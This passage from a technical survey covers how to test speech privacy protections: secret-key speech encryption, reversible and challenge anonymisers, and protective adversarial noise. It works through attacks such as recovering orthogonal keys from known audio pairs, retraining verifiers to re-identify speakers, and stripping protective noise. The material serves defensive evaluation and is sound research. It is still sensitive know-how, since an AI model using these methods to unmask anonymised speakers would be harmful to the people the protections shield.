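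Neither study tested voice, and the second names voice embeddings as future work. The geometry does not depend on faces, so an attacker who can submit speaker embeddings directly should be able to use the basic method. A caller who can submit only audio has a harder task, because each test requires speech with a particular embedding. Even the inverse model of Hwang and colleagues, with an average similarity of 0.84, misses the requested direction by about 33 degrees. The attackers in the face studies also had the target system's feature extractor, whereas Hwang and colleagues used a different network. In their survey of earlier work, Hwang and colleagues list Occam, a voice attack that uses only the system's decisions and takes at least 10,000 queries. But Occam needs recordings of the victim and alters existing audio instead of recovering a template.

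### Withholding scores and limiting attempts

Hiding the score slows these attacks but does not prevent them, so it works best with a limit on attempts. The table shows how long each attack would take if the system allowed five attempts per account per day.

| Attack | Tested on | What the system reveals | Attempts | Time at five a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, fixed queries | Voice | Score | 50 | 10 days |
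| Hwang and colleagues, adaptive search | Voice | Score | about 200 to 1,000 | 40 to 200 days |
| Rahimi and colleagues, selected queries | Faces | Score | about 50 | 10 days |
| Rahimi and colleagues, with a face generator | Faces | Decision | about 2,000 | 400 days |
| Rahimi and colleagues, geometry alone | Faces | Decision | 10,360 to 11,260 | about 6 years |

These times assume that every comparison counts as an attempt. A limit on the login page does not slow an attacker who can send requests directly to the scoring service or run the comparison on a phone they control. A monitor that looks for gradually improving attempts may miss the 50-query voice attack, because the attacker chooses all the recordings in advance. Most of those recordings should fail, though, so locking the account after ten failures would usually stop the attack.

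Rahimi and colleagues also suggest adding noise to scores or varying the threshold, but did not measure the effect. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can repeat the same query and average the answers, which reduces the noise to a tenth after 100 repetitions. Returning the same noisy answer to a repeated query or rounding the score would prevent this.

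## Testing secret-key and reversible speech protection

Some protection systems are designed so that the original recording can be recovered. A hospital may want to share disguised interviews with researchers but recover the real voices if a dispute arises, and a court may insist on the unaltered recording. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* describes recoverable anonymisation as a recent direction, since most anonymisers are irreversible by design. Other systems use a secret key so that a cloud service can process speech without being able to understand it.

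A reversible speech protection system with a secret key should restore audio that closely matches the original when given the right key, and fidelity scores measure this well. It should also prevent anyone without the key from recovering the words or the speaker's identity. Studies often support this second claim by decrypting with a random wrong key and reporting a low PSNR, but that is much weaker evidence than it seems.

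### Why a low score with the wrong key proves little

Suppose a program hides a recording by cutting its waveform into blocks of 10 samples and changing the sign of some samples in every block. A 10-bit key decides which ones, so there are 1,024 keys. Decrypting with a wrong key leaves some samples with the wrong sign, and the error at each of these is twice the sample's value. If those samples carry a share w of the recording's power P, then

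MSE = 4wP

A random wrong key gets about half the signs wrong, so the MSE is about 2P. For the earlier example recording with a power of 0.005, that gives a PSNR of 20.0 dB, 3 dB worse than silence. The lowest PSNR, 17.0 dB, comes from the key with all ten bits wrong. That key only inverts the recording's polarity, which is inaudible, so a listener still hears every word in the speaker's voice.

A wrong-key test also covers only attackers who use the official decryption program. An attacker may do better by training a recogniser on encrypted speech or by working out the key.

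Research on faces has used both kinds of scoring. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) reports a PSNR of 31.2 dB for faces restored with the right key, 14.3 dB when one bit of the key is wrong and 12.1 dB for a random key. The low wrong-key figures alone do not establish that those faces are unrecognisable, because two ordinary photographs of the same person had a PSNR of only 10.4 dB in Guo and Du's example. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) tests the same three kinds of key but measures how often face recognisers accept the result as the original person. Recognisers did not accept faces restored with wrong keys for any method except G2Face, a failure that PSNR might not have revealed.

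### Shuffling, flipping and orthogonal matrices

Researchers at Tokyo Metropolitan University have developed a family of secret-key methods for protecting speech. The owner of a speech-recognition network encrypts its first layer, places the network on a cloud server and gives the key to authorised users. Users encrypt each recording with the key before sending it, and the server runs the network without decrypting anything.

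The methods divide a waveform into blocks of M samples, or a spectrogram into squares of M × M cells, and write each block as a row of numbers x. They then change every block in one of three ways:

- Shuffling rearranges the numbers in an order set by the key.
- Flipping changes the sign of the numbers that the key selects, as in the example above.
- The random orthogonal matrix method replaces x with xK, where K is a square matrix of random numbers that satisfies KKᵀ = I. Here Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

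Shuffling and flipping are special cases of the third method, because a matrix that reorders numbers or changes their signs is also orthogonal. The server can work on encrypted blocks because the network's first layer only multiplies each block by a set of filters. If the owner replaces each filter e, written as a column, with Kᵀe, the key cancels:

(xK)(Kᵀe) = xe

The rest of the network then receives exactly what it would have received from unencrypted speech.

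For spectrogram blocks of 3 × 3 cells, flipping has 512 possible keys and shuffling has 362,880, few enough for a laptop to try them all. Orthogonal matrices can't all be tried because their entries vary continuously, but that continuity also makes an approximate key useful. A matrix that is off by a rotation of 10 degrees in every direction returns audio whose error has about 3% of the signal's power, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 dB, whereas one wrong key bit in a standard cipher such as AES ruins the output.

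### What the encryption leaves unchanged

Take two blocks x and y, encrypted with the same orthogonal matrix. The squared distance between the encrypted blocks is

‖xK − yK‖² = (x − y)KKᵀ(x − y)ᵀ = (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ = ‖x − y‖²

The matrix therefore preserves the distance between any two blocks. It also preserves the distance between frames made of several blocks, because the squared distance between two frames is the sum of the squared distances between their corresponding blocks. Setting y = 0 shows that the matrix preserves each block's energy as well.

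An eavesdropper without the key can see where the speech pauses, how loud each moment is and which moments resemble one another. At 16,000 samples a second, a block of 10 samples lasts 0.625 milliseconds. The waveform of a voice with a pitch of 200 Hz repeats every 5 milliseconds, or eight blocks, so the rise and fall of energy from block to block can reveal the pitch.

### Recovering the key from known pairs

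Suppose the attacker has some original blocks together with their encrypted versions. Stack the originals as the rows of a matrix X and the encrypted blocks as the rows of Y, so that Y = XK. Finding the orthogonal matrix that best turns X into Y is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

K̂ = argmin ‖XK − Y‖², with KKᵀ = I

Expanding the square gives

‖XK − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(KᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on K, so the attacker has to make tr(KᵀXᵀY) as large as possible. A singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers σᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then becomes Σᵢ σᵢZᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀKᵀU. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives

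K̂ = UVᵀ

For an example in two dimensions, suppose the attacker knows that (3, 1) became (1, 3). One pair is not enough, because either a swap of the two numbers or a rotation would explain it. A second pair, in which (1, 2) became (−1, 2), rules out the swap. For these two pairs, XᵀY has the rows (2, 11) and (−1, 7).

A rotation has the rows (c, s) and (−s, c), with c² + s² = 1. Its trace is

c(2 + 7) + s(11 + 1) = 9c + 12s

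This has a maximum of 15, when c = 0.6 and s = 0.8. The best reflection reaches only 11.2, so the key is the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). This key reproduces both pairs exactly. If the attacker intercepts the block (2, 1), multiplying it by Kᵀ gives the original, (2, −1).

For blocks of 10 samples, ten linearly independent pairs determine the key, and 6 milliseconds of known speech could in principle supply them. An attacker would want more because neighbouring blocks of real speech are similar and software rounds the encrypted values, but one second provides 1,600 blocks. A recorded greeting that the user also sent through the service might be enough, and the recovered key would decrypt everything else sent under it. Attackers can apply the same method to anonymised voices, using pairs of speaker embeddings.

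The cloud provider may be able to recover the key without a recording. It stores the encrypted filters, and if the owner built the service from a public network without changing its first layer, the original filters are public. A filter written as a row e becomes eK, just as a block of speech does, so ten independent filters are also enough to recover the key. Even if the owner adjusted the filters slightly, the Procrustes solution should be close to the key.

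### The first secret-key studies

Niwa, Shiota and Kiya (2023), in *A privacy-preserving method using secret key for convolutional neural network-based speech classification*, tested two ways of encrypting speech with a secret key, shuffling and flipping. With the right key, a recogniser's word error rate was 4.4%, the same as on unencrypted speech. With a wrong key, the rate was 97.8% for flipping but only 11.9% for shuffling, so shuffling left most of the words recoverable. They also tried to reverse the encryption with a phase-reconstruction algorithm and an attack designed for encrypted images. They judged the results mainly by looking at spectrograms and did not measure how well the words or speaker could be recognised in the reconstructed audio.

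*Speech privacy-preserving methods using secret key for convolutional neural network models* (Niwa, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) added random orthogonal matrices. The recogniser worked on spectrograms in blocks of 3 × 3 cells, and the speaker verifier on waveforms in blocks of 10 samples.

| Key and method | Word error rate | Speaker EER |
|---|---|---|
| Right key, any method | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| Wrong key, shuffling | 14.2% | 33.3% |
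| Wrong key, flipping | 98.3% | 34.1% |
| Wrong key, orthogonal matrix | 97.6% | 35.1% |

In these tests, a wrong key means that the speech and the network were encrypted with different keys. The results show that an unauthorised user gets poor service from the encrypted network, but they provide less evidence about an attacker who has their own network. When the researchers gave an ordinary recogniser waveforms encrypted with orthogonal matrices, its word error rate was 94.8% for blocks of 128 samples but only 57.6% for blocks of 10 and 28.9% for blocks of 5.

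The choice of wrong key also matters. The researchers tried 1,000 wrong matrices on three speaker verifiers. The standard deviation of the EER was about 8 percentage points for blocks of 3 samples, 5 points for blocks of 5 and 1.6 points for blocks of 10, so with small blocks the average EER hides some very weak keys. The researchers also found that these weak keys did not always produce speech numerically closer to speech encrypted with the right key, which is direct evidence that a distance score can miss the keys that expose a speaker.

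### Several keys and an attacker who trains

Tanaka, Kiya and Shiota (2025), in *Voice Privacy Preservation with Multiple Random Orthogonal Secret Keys*, tried to strengthen the method by using up to nine matrices in rotation. With three matrices, blocks 1, 4 and 7 share one key and blocks 2, 5 and 8 share another. With the right keys, networks based on the pre-trained speech model wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 1.76% and an equal error rate of 3.66%, the same as without encryption.

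They tested two attackers, neither of whom had the key:

- The ignorant attacker holds only the encrypted recordings. This attacker runs ready-made speech and speaker recognisers on them and compares the voices with unencrypted enrolment speech.
- The semi-informed attacker also knows the encryption method. This attacker encrypts public speech with a new random key for every utterance, retrains both recognisers on it, and compares encrypted recordings with encrypted enrolment speech.

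| Number of matrices | Ignorant: word error rate | Ignorant: EER | Semi-informed: word error rate | Semi-informed: EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6% | 33.1% | 3.66% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 44.8% | 7.53% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 46.3% | 9.95% | 22.8% |
| 7 | 96.8% | 46.5% | 11.4% | 26.9% |
| 9 | 97.5% | 46.8% | 11.2% | 27.0% |

With nine matrices, the ignorant attacker gets almost every word wrong, while the semi-informed attacker gets about nine in ten right. A wrong-key test would not have revealed this. With five matrices, speech encrypted under the wrong keys had a word error rate of 96.6% on the encrypted network, compared with 9.95% for the attacker who trained without any key. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the method still offers some protection, particularly for the speaker's identity. The EER of 27.0% partly supports that conclusion, but a minority of speakers may still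 be easy to identify, and going from seven matrices to nine added almost no protection.

Training on many random keys probably teaches a recogniser to rely on features that no key can change. Rotating the matrices preserves each block's energy and the distances between blocks that share a matrix.

The design may also leak part of the key. The filters in wav2vec 2.0 cover 10 samples but advance by 5, so neighbouring blocks overlap and each sample normally appears in two encrypted blocks. After decryption, the last five samples of one block must equal the first five of the next. If yᵢ and yᵢ₊₁ are the encrypted blocks, Q is the first five columns of Kᵀ and P is the last five, then

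yᵢP = yᵢ₊₁Q

An attacker can write one such equation for every pair of neighbours without knowing any of the original speech. Given enough varied speech and little rounding, the equations determine P and Q except for an unknown 5 × 5 orthogonal matrix that multiplies both. The attacker then has to deal with blocks of 5 samples instead of 10. The same argument holds with several keys, where P comes from one key and Q from the next.

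Tanaka and colleagues did not test this attack or one with known pairs. They also did not give either attacker the encrypted network, although the cloud provider has it. Using several matrices would not stop the Procrustes attack. With nine matrices in rotation, one second of known speech still supplies more than 170 blocks per matrix, and the server stores a separate encrypted copy of the first layer for each one.

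### SpeechGuard

*SpeechGuard* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets different listeners recover different parts of the same recording. It disguises a voice by stretching some frequencies and compressing others, with new random settings for each segment of speech. Someone who has the settings can reverse the change. The system also finds sensitive words, such as names, and encrypts them with AES.

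To test authorised recovery, the researchers simulated 3,000 conversations between two speakers. Listeners with the settings for speaker A heard A's voice restored to an EER of 7.3%, while B's remained at 35.3%. A recogniser missed 1.3% of the sensitive words that these listeners could decrypt and 99.7% of those they could not. Restricting recovery by listener therefore worked, although the restored voice did not fully match the original, which had an EER of 0.8%.

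The researchers tested the attack on three collections of speech and averaged the figures across them. One of the collections had also supplied the recordings for the simulated conversations. The attacker knew the allowed range of the settings and reversed the disguise with random guesses.

| Version | Speaker EER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Protected | 33.5% | 10.2% |
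| After a random guess at the settings | 35.9% | 27.0% |
| Restored with the right settings | 7.1% | 9.9% |

In a simulation of 10,000 guesses, 15.87% reduced the distortion and the rest increased it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot tell the good guesses from the bad. But judging by the word error rate, bad guesses tend to garble the words, so a speech recogniser's confidence might help the attacker discard them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that restoring a whole recording requires a correct guess for every stretch of speech. However, the attacker may need only one good stretch to identify the speaker.

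The verifier was trained only on ordinary speech. Since the method is public, an attacker could disguise other people's recordings with random settings and retrain a verifier on them, as Tanaka's semi-informed attacker did. Without such a test, the EER of 33.5% applies only to an ignorant attacker, who does not account for the disguise.

### IO-RAE

*IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) protects keywords rather than voices. A language model proposes misleading replacements for important words. The system then makes the original words quieter and adds noise that causes speech recognisers to transcribe the replacements. It hides a description of the noise in the least significant bits of the audio so that an authorised listener can subtract the noise.

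Authorised recovery scores very well on fidelity, with signal-to-noise ratios of 42.8, 53.1 and 54.8 dB on three collections. The abstract also reports a 0% error rate for recovered audio, but this appears to be the share of recordings that a recogniser still transcribed as the misleading text. It is not a word error rate against the original transcript.

The attacks tested were speech recognisers, including Google's commercial one, and attempts to remove the noise by filtering, smoothing or compression. With each of the seven removal methods, the original recogniser identified the true keywords in at most 1.5% of recordings. Five other recognisers identified them in up to 14.5%.

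Zhu and colleagues do not describe a secret key. Anyone who knows the format could apparently extract the hidden data and run the recovery, so an attacker's result may also score 54.8 dB. The system also leaves most of the speaker's voice unchanged, and the study includes no speaker test. An earlier paper, *On The Generation and Removal of Speaker Adversarial Perturbation For Voice-Privacy Protection* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did aim to hide the speaker with noise that its creator can remove.

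### Rano and The Content Leash

Rano, which Wang, Zhang and Qu introduced in 2025, uses an invertible neural network, in which every step can be reversed. A secret key generates the embedding of an invented speaker. The network uses that embedding to turn the original spectrogram into an anonymised one, and running the network backwards restores the original almost exactly.

Talukder, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Content Leash*, rebuilt Rano from its published description and found that training could reward the network for hiding the speaker by making the speech unintelligible. One part of the training objective pushes the anonymised voice's embedding away from the real speaker's and towards the invented speaker's. Another part requires the network to leave the spectrogram unchanged when it receives the real speaker's embedding. Neither part requires the anonymised speech to remain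 intelligible.

In Talukder and colleagues' experiment, the EER reached 41.6%, which suggests strong anonymity, but the word error rate was 117.6%. They then added two penalties, one for the squared difference between the anonymised and original spectrograms and one for values outside the original's range. After the same amount of training, the EER was 21.2% and the word error rate 8.3%, so about half of the apparent anonymity had come from damage to the speech. The comparison used one training run and 50 utterances, and Rano's published word error rate of 11.9% suggests that the original system did not have this fault.

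The final version had an EER of 26.3% on 38 new speakers and 27.9% with a verifier not used in training. After authorised recovery, the voice had a cosine similarity of 0.949 to the original, the same as an unprotected spectrogram converted to audio. But recovery starts from the anonymised spectrogram, so a user who keeps only the anonymised audio may not get the same result.

Talukder and colleagues also tested keys at several distances from the correct key. The table shows their results beside those published for Rano. The two studies measured distance differently, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

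| Distance from the right key | Voice similarity, The Content Leash | Voice similarity, Rano |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (right key) | 0.953 | 0.878 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.044 | 0.095 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0.041 | 0.128 |

Different speakers in the Content Leash test had an average similarity of 0.077, so none of its wrong keys restored the voice. Rano's similarities are also low, but they rise as the key gets closer to the correct one, which an attacker could use to guide a search. The new system shows no rise down to a distance of 0.1. Since the network is continuous, the similarity must rise at some smaller distance, but a random guess is very unlikely to be that close.

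The 26.3% comes from an ignorant attacker. Nobody retrained a verifier on the system's output, so its resistance to an informed attacker is unknown.

### Recovering the name instead of the voice

An investigator may need only the speaker's name. Zheng, Hua and Miao (2026), in *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking*, hide a 192-bit watermark in anonymised speech. Each bit records the sign of one value in the original speaker's embedding. An authority extracts the bits and compares them with embeddings of known people. This comparison gave an average EER of about 0.96%, compared with about 40% for an attacker who retrained a verifier on the anonymised speech but ignored the watermark.

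The protection depends entirely on who can read the watermark, and the experiment used a publicly available decoder. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with that decoder and suitable reference recordings could identify speakers as the authority does. Recovery also fails easily, since playing the speech 25% faster raised the authority's EER to about 49%.

### A test matrix

A complete test covers five situations and scores each for fidelity, words and speaker.

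| Situation | What the tester does | Fidelity | Words | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right key | Restores the audio as intended | Close to that of unprotected conversion | Word error rate close to the original's | Acceptance close to the ceiling |
| Near key | Changes one bit or makes a small numerical change, then searches from there | Should not improve steadily as the key gets closer | No better than with a random key | No better than with a random key |
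| Random key | Tries at least 1,000 keys | Average and range | Lowest word error rate for any key | Highest acceptance for any key |
| No key | Trains recognisers on speech protected with random keys | Best reconstruction, if there is one | Word error rate after training | Acceptance compared with the floor, and EER |
| Known pairs | Estimates the key from 1, 10 and 100 pairs, then attacks other recordings | Change with the number of pairs | Change with the number of pairs | Change with the number of pairs |

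The tester should publish the worst result among the random keys tested as well as the average, because an attacker can keep trying new keys. If none of 1,000 random keys reveals the speaker, as many as 0.3% of all keys could still do so, at 95% confidence.

Known pairs help an attacker most when a system reuses its key. In SpeechGuard, a known pair reveals the settings for only one stretch of speech, because the next stretch has new ones. The Content Leash experiment used one key for all of a speaker's recordings. An attacker who has the network and one known pair could search for the key that turns the original into the anonymised version, then use that key to restore the speaker's other recordings. None of the speech experiments by Niwa, Tanaka, Zhang, Zhu, Talukder and their colleagues tested an attacker with known pairs.

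## Testing anonymised speech and protective noise

Voice anonymisation replaces the speaker's voice but keeps the words. Protective noise leaves the voice recognisable to people but causes neural networks to compute misleading speaker embeddings. A helpline might anonymise its calls before sharing them with researchers, while someone posting a video might add protective noise to the soundtrack.

Fidelity to the original is a poor measure of whether either method works. An anonymiser is supposed to produce different audio, so a high MSE is intended, but the speaker may still be identifiable. Protective noise, by contrast, is meant to change the audio very little. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the noise had less than a thousandth of the recording's power. For the earlier example recording, with a power of 0.005, that would give a PSNR of about 54 dB. An attacker who obtains the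 protected file therefore already has a nearly perfect copy and needs only a verifier that works despite the noise.

### The third VoicePrivacy Challenge

In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report the results of the 2024 contest, in which 13 teams entered 36 anonymisers. Each anonymiser had to give every utterance a new voice without using speaker labels, while preserving the words and the speaker's emotion.

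The contest uses an informed attacker, who has the anonymiser and several ordinary recordings of each target. The attacker trains an ECAPA-TDNN on anonymised audiobook recordings of 921 other people. They then anonymise the target's ordinary recordings, average the embeddings, and compare the result with the embedding of the recording under attack.

Champion, Thebaud and colleagues (2021), in *On the Invertibility of a Voice Privacy System Using Embedding Alignment*, measured the effect of these steps on the main baseline of the 2020 contest. An attacker who compared anonymised speech with ordinary enrolment speech had an EER of 49.0% for women and 42.6% for men. Anonymising the enrolment speech as well lowered these to 29.4% and 29.1%, and also retraining the network lowered them to 17.1% and 14.1%. Most of the apparent protection therefore depended on the attacker using ordinary enrolment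 speech and a network that had not been retrained.

The table shows some of the 2024 systems. The emotion score is the share of recordings that a classifier labelled correctly, averaged over four emotions, so guessing gives 25%.

| System | Method | Speaker EER | Word error rate | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original recordings | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| B2 | Shifts the resonances of the voice | 4.5% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
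| B1 | Replaces the speaker embedding | 6.1% | 2.9% | 42.8% |
| T8-2 | Replaces each frame with similar frames from another speaker | 6.9% | 3.1% | 56.7% |
| T9 | Blends speech features from several speakers | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61.0% |
| T8-5 | Uses T8-1 or T8-2 at random | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47.1% |
| T8-1 | Transcribes the speech and has a synthesiser read it | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

B2 represents the frequency of each resonance as an angle φ and replaces φ with φ^α, where α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.9. At α = 0.8, a resonance at 500 Hz moves to about 690 Hz. This makes the words harder to understand, but the attacker's retrained network identifies speakers as well as it does on the original recordings.

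T8-1, at the other extreme, passes only text to the synthesiser, which removes the speaker's voice but also most of the emotion. The words remain, so the speaker's vocabulary or subject may still identify them.

T8-5 is harder to judge because it doesn't protect every utterance in the same way. Its description gives a 40% chance of using T8-2, but the emotion scores and EERs of its three versions make more sense if the 40% applies to T8-1. About 60% of the utterances would then have only the protection of T8-2, whose own EER is 6.9%. An attacker who could tell the two kinds of output apart might concentrate on the T8-2 utterances. Even if the attack judged those perfectly, but could only guess on the other 40%, it would be wrong on half of the guesses, so the overall EER would still be 20%.

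The contest also relied on each team to anonymise the data that trained the attacker. The organisers say that the T10-2 team did not follow the rules for this step, which may have weakened the attack. This matters because T10-2 had the best balance of privacy and usefulness among systems with an EER above 40%. A tester should generate the attacker's training data independently.

Averages over all speakers can hide unequal protection. System T17 had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, while T33-2 had 24% for women and 37% for men.

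### Stronger attackers

The organisers next invited teams to attack the anonymisers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes 55 attacks by 11 teams on seven systems, including T8-5 and T10-2. The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points compared with the standard attacker, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%.

One team had the best attack on six of the seven systems. It adapted a speaker network trained on ordinary speech to anonymised speech by training a small set of added weights. Starting from a network that could already distinguish voices probably helped. The best attack on T8-5 combined an ECAPA-TDNN trained on mixed data with a separate scoring model trained on anonymised speech.

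The challenge report concludes that earlier tests overestimated privacy, although the best anonymisers still had EERs above 25%. The later results paper puts the EERs of the four strongest systems above 20% in one place and below 20% in another. The figure below 20% cannot be right, because these systems started at 40% to 43% and no attack lowered an EER by more than 18 points.

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, specifies a stronger standard attacker for the next contest. It uses WavLM, a large speech network trained on 94,000 hours of audio. The organisers trained WavLM further on about 9,000 hours of speech that other software had converted from one voice to another, and each team then adapts it to the anonymiser being tested. The table compares the new attacker's results with those of the 2024 attacker on the same baselines.

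| Anonymiser | EER, 2024 test | EER, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| B2, shifted resonances | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| B3, synthesis from phonetic transcripts | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| B4, audio codec with a language model | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| B5, simplified speech features and original pitch | 34.3% | 21.3% |

B4 looked safer than B3 in 2024 but less safe in 2026, so a test with a weak attacker can get even the ranking of systems wrong. The stronger network may not be the only reason EER fell, however. The 2026 test also compares women's voices with men's, which roughly doubles the number of different-speaker pairs, and some of the added pairs may be easy to tell apart. *LiveAnon* (2026), a study of anonymisation for live speech, reports its results under the two contests' rules separately because they are not directly comparable.

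### Identifying people by the timing of their speech

Changing the sound of a voice can leave its rhythm intact. B3, for example, replaces the speaker embedding and randomly changes the pitch and loudness of each phone, but gives the synthesiser the original phone durations.

Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, attacked B3 using only those durations and the identities of the phones. They represented each phone as a vector with 336 entries, one for each phone class, where the classes account for stress and position in the word. The entry for the phone's class holds the phone's length in frames, and all other entries are zero. They trained an ECAPA-TDNN on sequences of these vectors to distinguish 2,338 speakers.

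The attackers trained this network on original speech and applied it to anonymised speech without retraining. They compared it with a simpler attack that used each speaker's average phone durations, and with an ordinary speaker network retrained on anonymised audio. The table shows the EER on speech from B3, with the same number of utterances on each side of the comparison.

| Utterances on each side | Average durations | Sequence of durations | Retrained on audio |
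|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 25.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Eight utterances are enough for the sequence attack to identify speakers almost as reliably as the audio attack does. The contest's EER of 27.3% for B3 came from single anonymised utterances, so it is weak evidence of how well B3 protects a speaker who shares a long interview.

The attack used exact transcripts to locate the phones, whereas a real attacker would often depend on a speech recogniser. The phone sequence also contains information about the words, so the network could learn from these as well as from timing. For example, two passages from the same audiobook may share characters' names or an author's favourite expressions. Repeating the test with every phone set to the same length would show how much the durations contribute.

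The 2026 contest's multilingual baselines provide further evidence that rhythm and melody matter. BM2 transcribes speech and synthesises it again using the original phone durations and altered versions of the original pitch and loudness. BM3 is the same system except that the synthesiser estimates all three from the text. Across four languages, the average EER was 11.8% for BM2 and 40.5% for BM3. For English, the figures were 8.5% and 22.7%. The comparison does not separate the effect of duration from those of pitch and loudness, but together they clearly help the attacker.

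Discarding the original delivery does not necessarily make the words harder to recognise. BM3's average word error rate was 22.0%, compared with 31.0% for BM2. Neither system preserved much emotion, so the comparison cannot show how much emotion a better anonymiser would lose by changing the timing.

### Reversing the change of embedding

The main baseline of the 2020 contest replaces a speaker's embedding with an average of other people's. It finds the 200 voices in a collection that are furthest from the original, picks 100 of them at random and averages their embeddings. A synthesiser then combines the new embedding with the original pitch and phonetic features.

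Champion and colleagues tested whether a rotation could undo this process. They computed embeddings of original and anonymised recordings and looked for the rotation that best maps the first set onto the second. When the pairs are known, this is again the Procrustes problem. Applying the reverse rotation to an anonymised embedding gives an estimate of the original embedding but does not reconstruct the audio.

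They tested four conditions:

- In the supervised attack, the attacker runs enrolment recordings through the anonymiser and knows which original belongs to each output.
- In the unsupervised attack, the attacker has the same two sets of embeddings but does not know how they pair up. An algorithm called Wasserstein-Procrustes alternates between guessing the pairs and improving the rotation.
- In the supervised oracle, the attacker fits the rotation to the recordings under attack and their true originals, with the pairs known.
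- In the unsupervised oracle, the attacker has both versions of the recordings under attack, but not the pairs.

The table gives results for women and men, in that order. All the attacks use a speaker network retrained on anonymised speech, a separate rotation for each sex, and embeddings reduced from 512 to 70 numbers. The last column shows how often the nearest original embedding belonged to the right speaker.

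| Attack | EER | Nearest original from the right speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's retrained attacker, no rotation | 17.1%, 14.1% | not applicable |
| Supervised | 14.6%, 13.1% | 59.8%, 60.0% |
| Unsupervised | 14.0%, 13.2% | 57.4%, 61.4% |
| Supervised oracle | 12.1%, 8.7% | 98.8%, 98.0% |
| Unsupervised oracle | 13.1%, 10.0% | 99.0%, 98.4% |

The oracle results show how well a rotation can fit the data in the best case, when the attacker already has the recordings that the anonymiser was supposed to hide. In the two realistic conditions, the success rate falls to about 60%.

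Even the 60% may be inflated, because the search for the nearest original includes the exact recording from which each anonymised one was made. The EER uses separate enrolment utterances, and on that measure the rotation improves on the contest's attacker by only 1 to 3 points.

The unsupervised attack also has an advantage that a real attacker may lack, because its two sets come from the same recordings, with only the pairing withheld. Matching anonymised calls to an unrelated collection of podcasts would probably be harder.

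A rotation may work because the anonymiser's choice is less random than it seems. Each source voice has its own set of 200 distant voices, and averaging 100 of them removes much of the random variation. Similar speakers therefore tend to get similar replacements. A system that chooses a voice independently of the speaker would remove this pattern but could still leak identity through the pitch and phonetic features.

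Champion's doctoral thesis, *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), includes the inversion test as a measure of privacy and examines that second source of leakage. Champion found that the usual methods did not fully separate the words and pitch from the speaker's identity. Adversarial training had limited success, but vector quantisation, which replaces each feature vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, improved privacy significantly. Champion also found that the choice of target voices can bias a privacy test.

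The 2024 results are consistent with these findings. B1, a later version of the embedding-replacement method, had an EER of 6.1% against the retrained attacker, so an attacker could defeat it without a rotation. B5, which uses Champion's vector quantisation, had an EER of 34.3%, although the stronger 2026 test lowered that to 21.3%.

### Removing protective noise

Protective noise exploits a weakness of neural networks, whose output can change greatly after a small but carefully chosen change to the input. One method, MI-FGSM, adjusts the recording repeatedly:

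xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + a · sign(gᵢ₊₁))

Here g is a running average of the directions that make the speaker embedding less like the original, and a is the step size. The clip function keeps every sample within a fixed distance of its original value. Another method, SSED, trains a network to produce the noise in a single pass.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of noise under three assumptions about what the attacker knows. An ignorant attacker knows nothing about the noise. A semi-informed attacker can generate it, and so can train a noise remover on pairs of original and protected speech. In the well-informed case, the remover and the noise generator are trained together.

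The table shows selected results. Each EER is the average of the published values for men and women. The MSE uses large sample values, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

| Noise and treatment | SI-SNR | MSE | EER, targeted network | EER, another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | no error | 0 | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| MI-FGSM, untreated | 31.2 dB | 22.7 | 55.2% | 18.4% |
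| MI-FGSM, ignorant: random noise added | 23.9 dB | 138.9 | 14.1% | 6.6% |
| MI-FGSM, semi-informed: trained denoiser | 35.1 dB | 9.8 | 31.0% | 6.5% |
| SSED, untreated | 32.4 dB | 17.5 | 18.9% | 12.0% |
| SSED, ignorant: random noise added | 24.1 dB | 133.7 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| SSED, semi-informed: trained denoiser | 42.6 dB | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| SSED, well-informed: joint training | 50.3 dB | 0.28 | 1.4% | 1.7% |

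Adding random noise to a protected recording makes it less like the original but the speaker easier to identify. Against MI-FGSM, it raises the MSE sixfold while cutting the targeted network's EER from 55.2% to 14.1%. The trained denoiser more than halves the MSE but leaves an EER of 31.0%. The denoiser is therefore better by MSE, even though that network identifies speakers more accurately after random noise is added. The protective noise depends on a precise pattern, which random noise probably disrupts.

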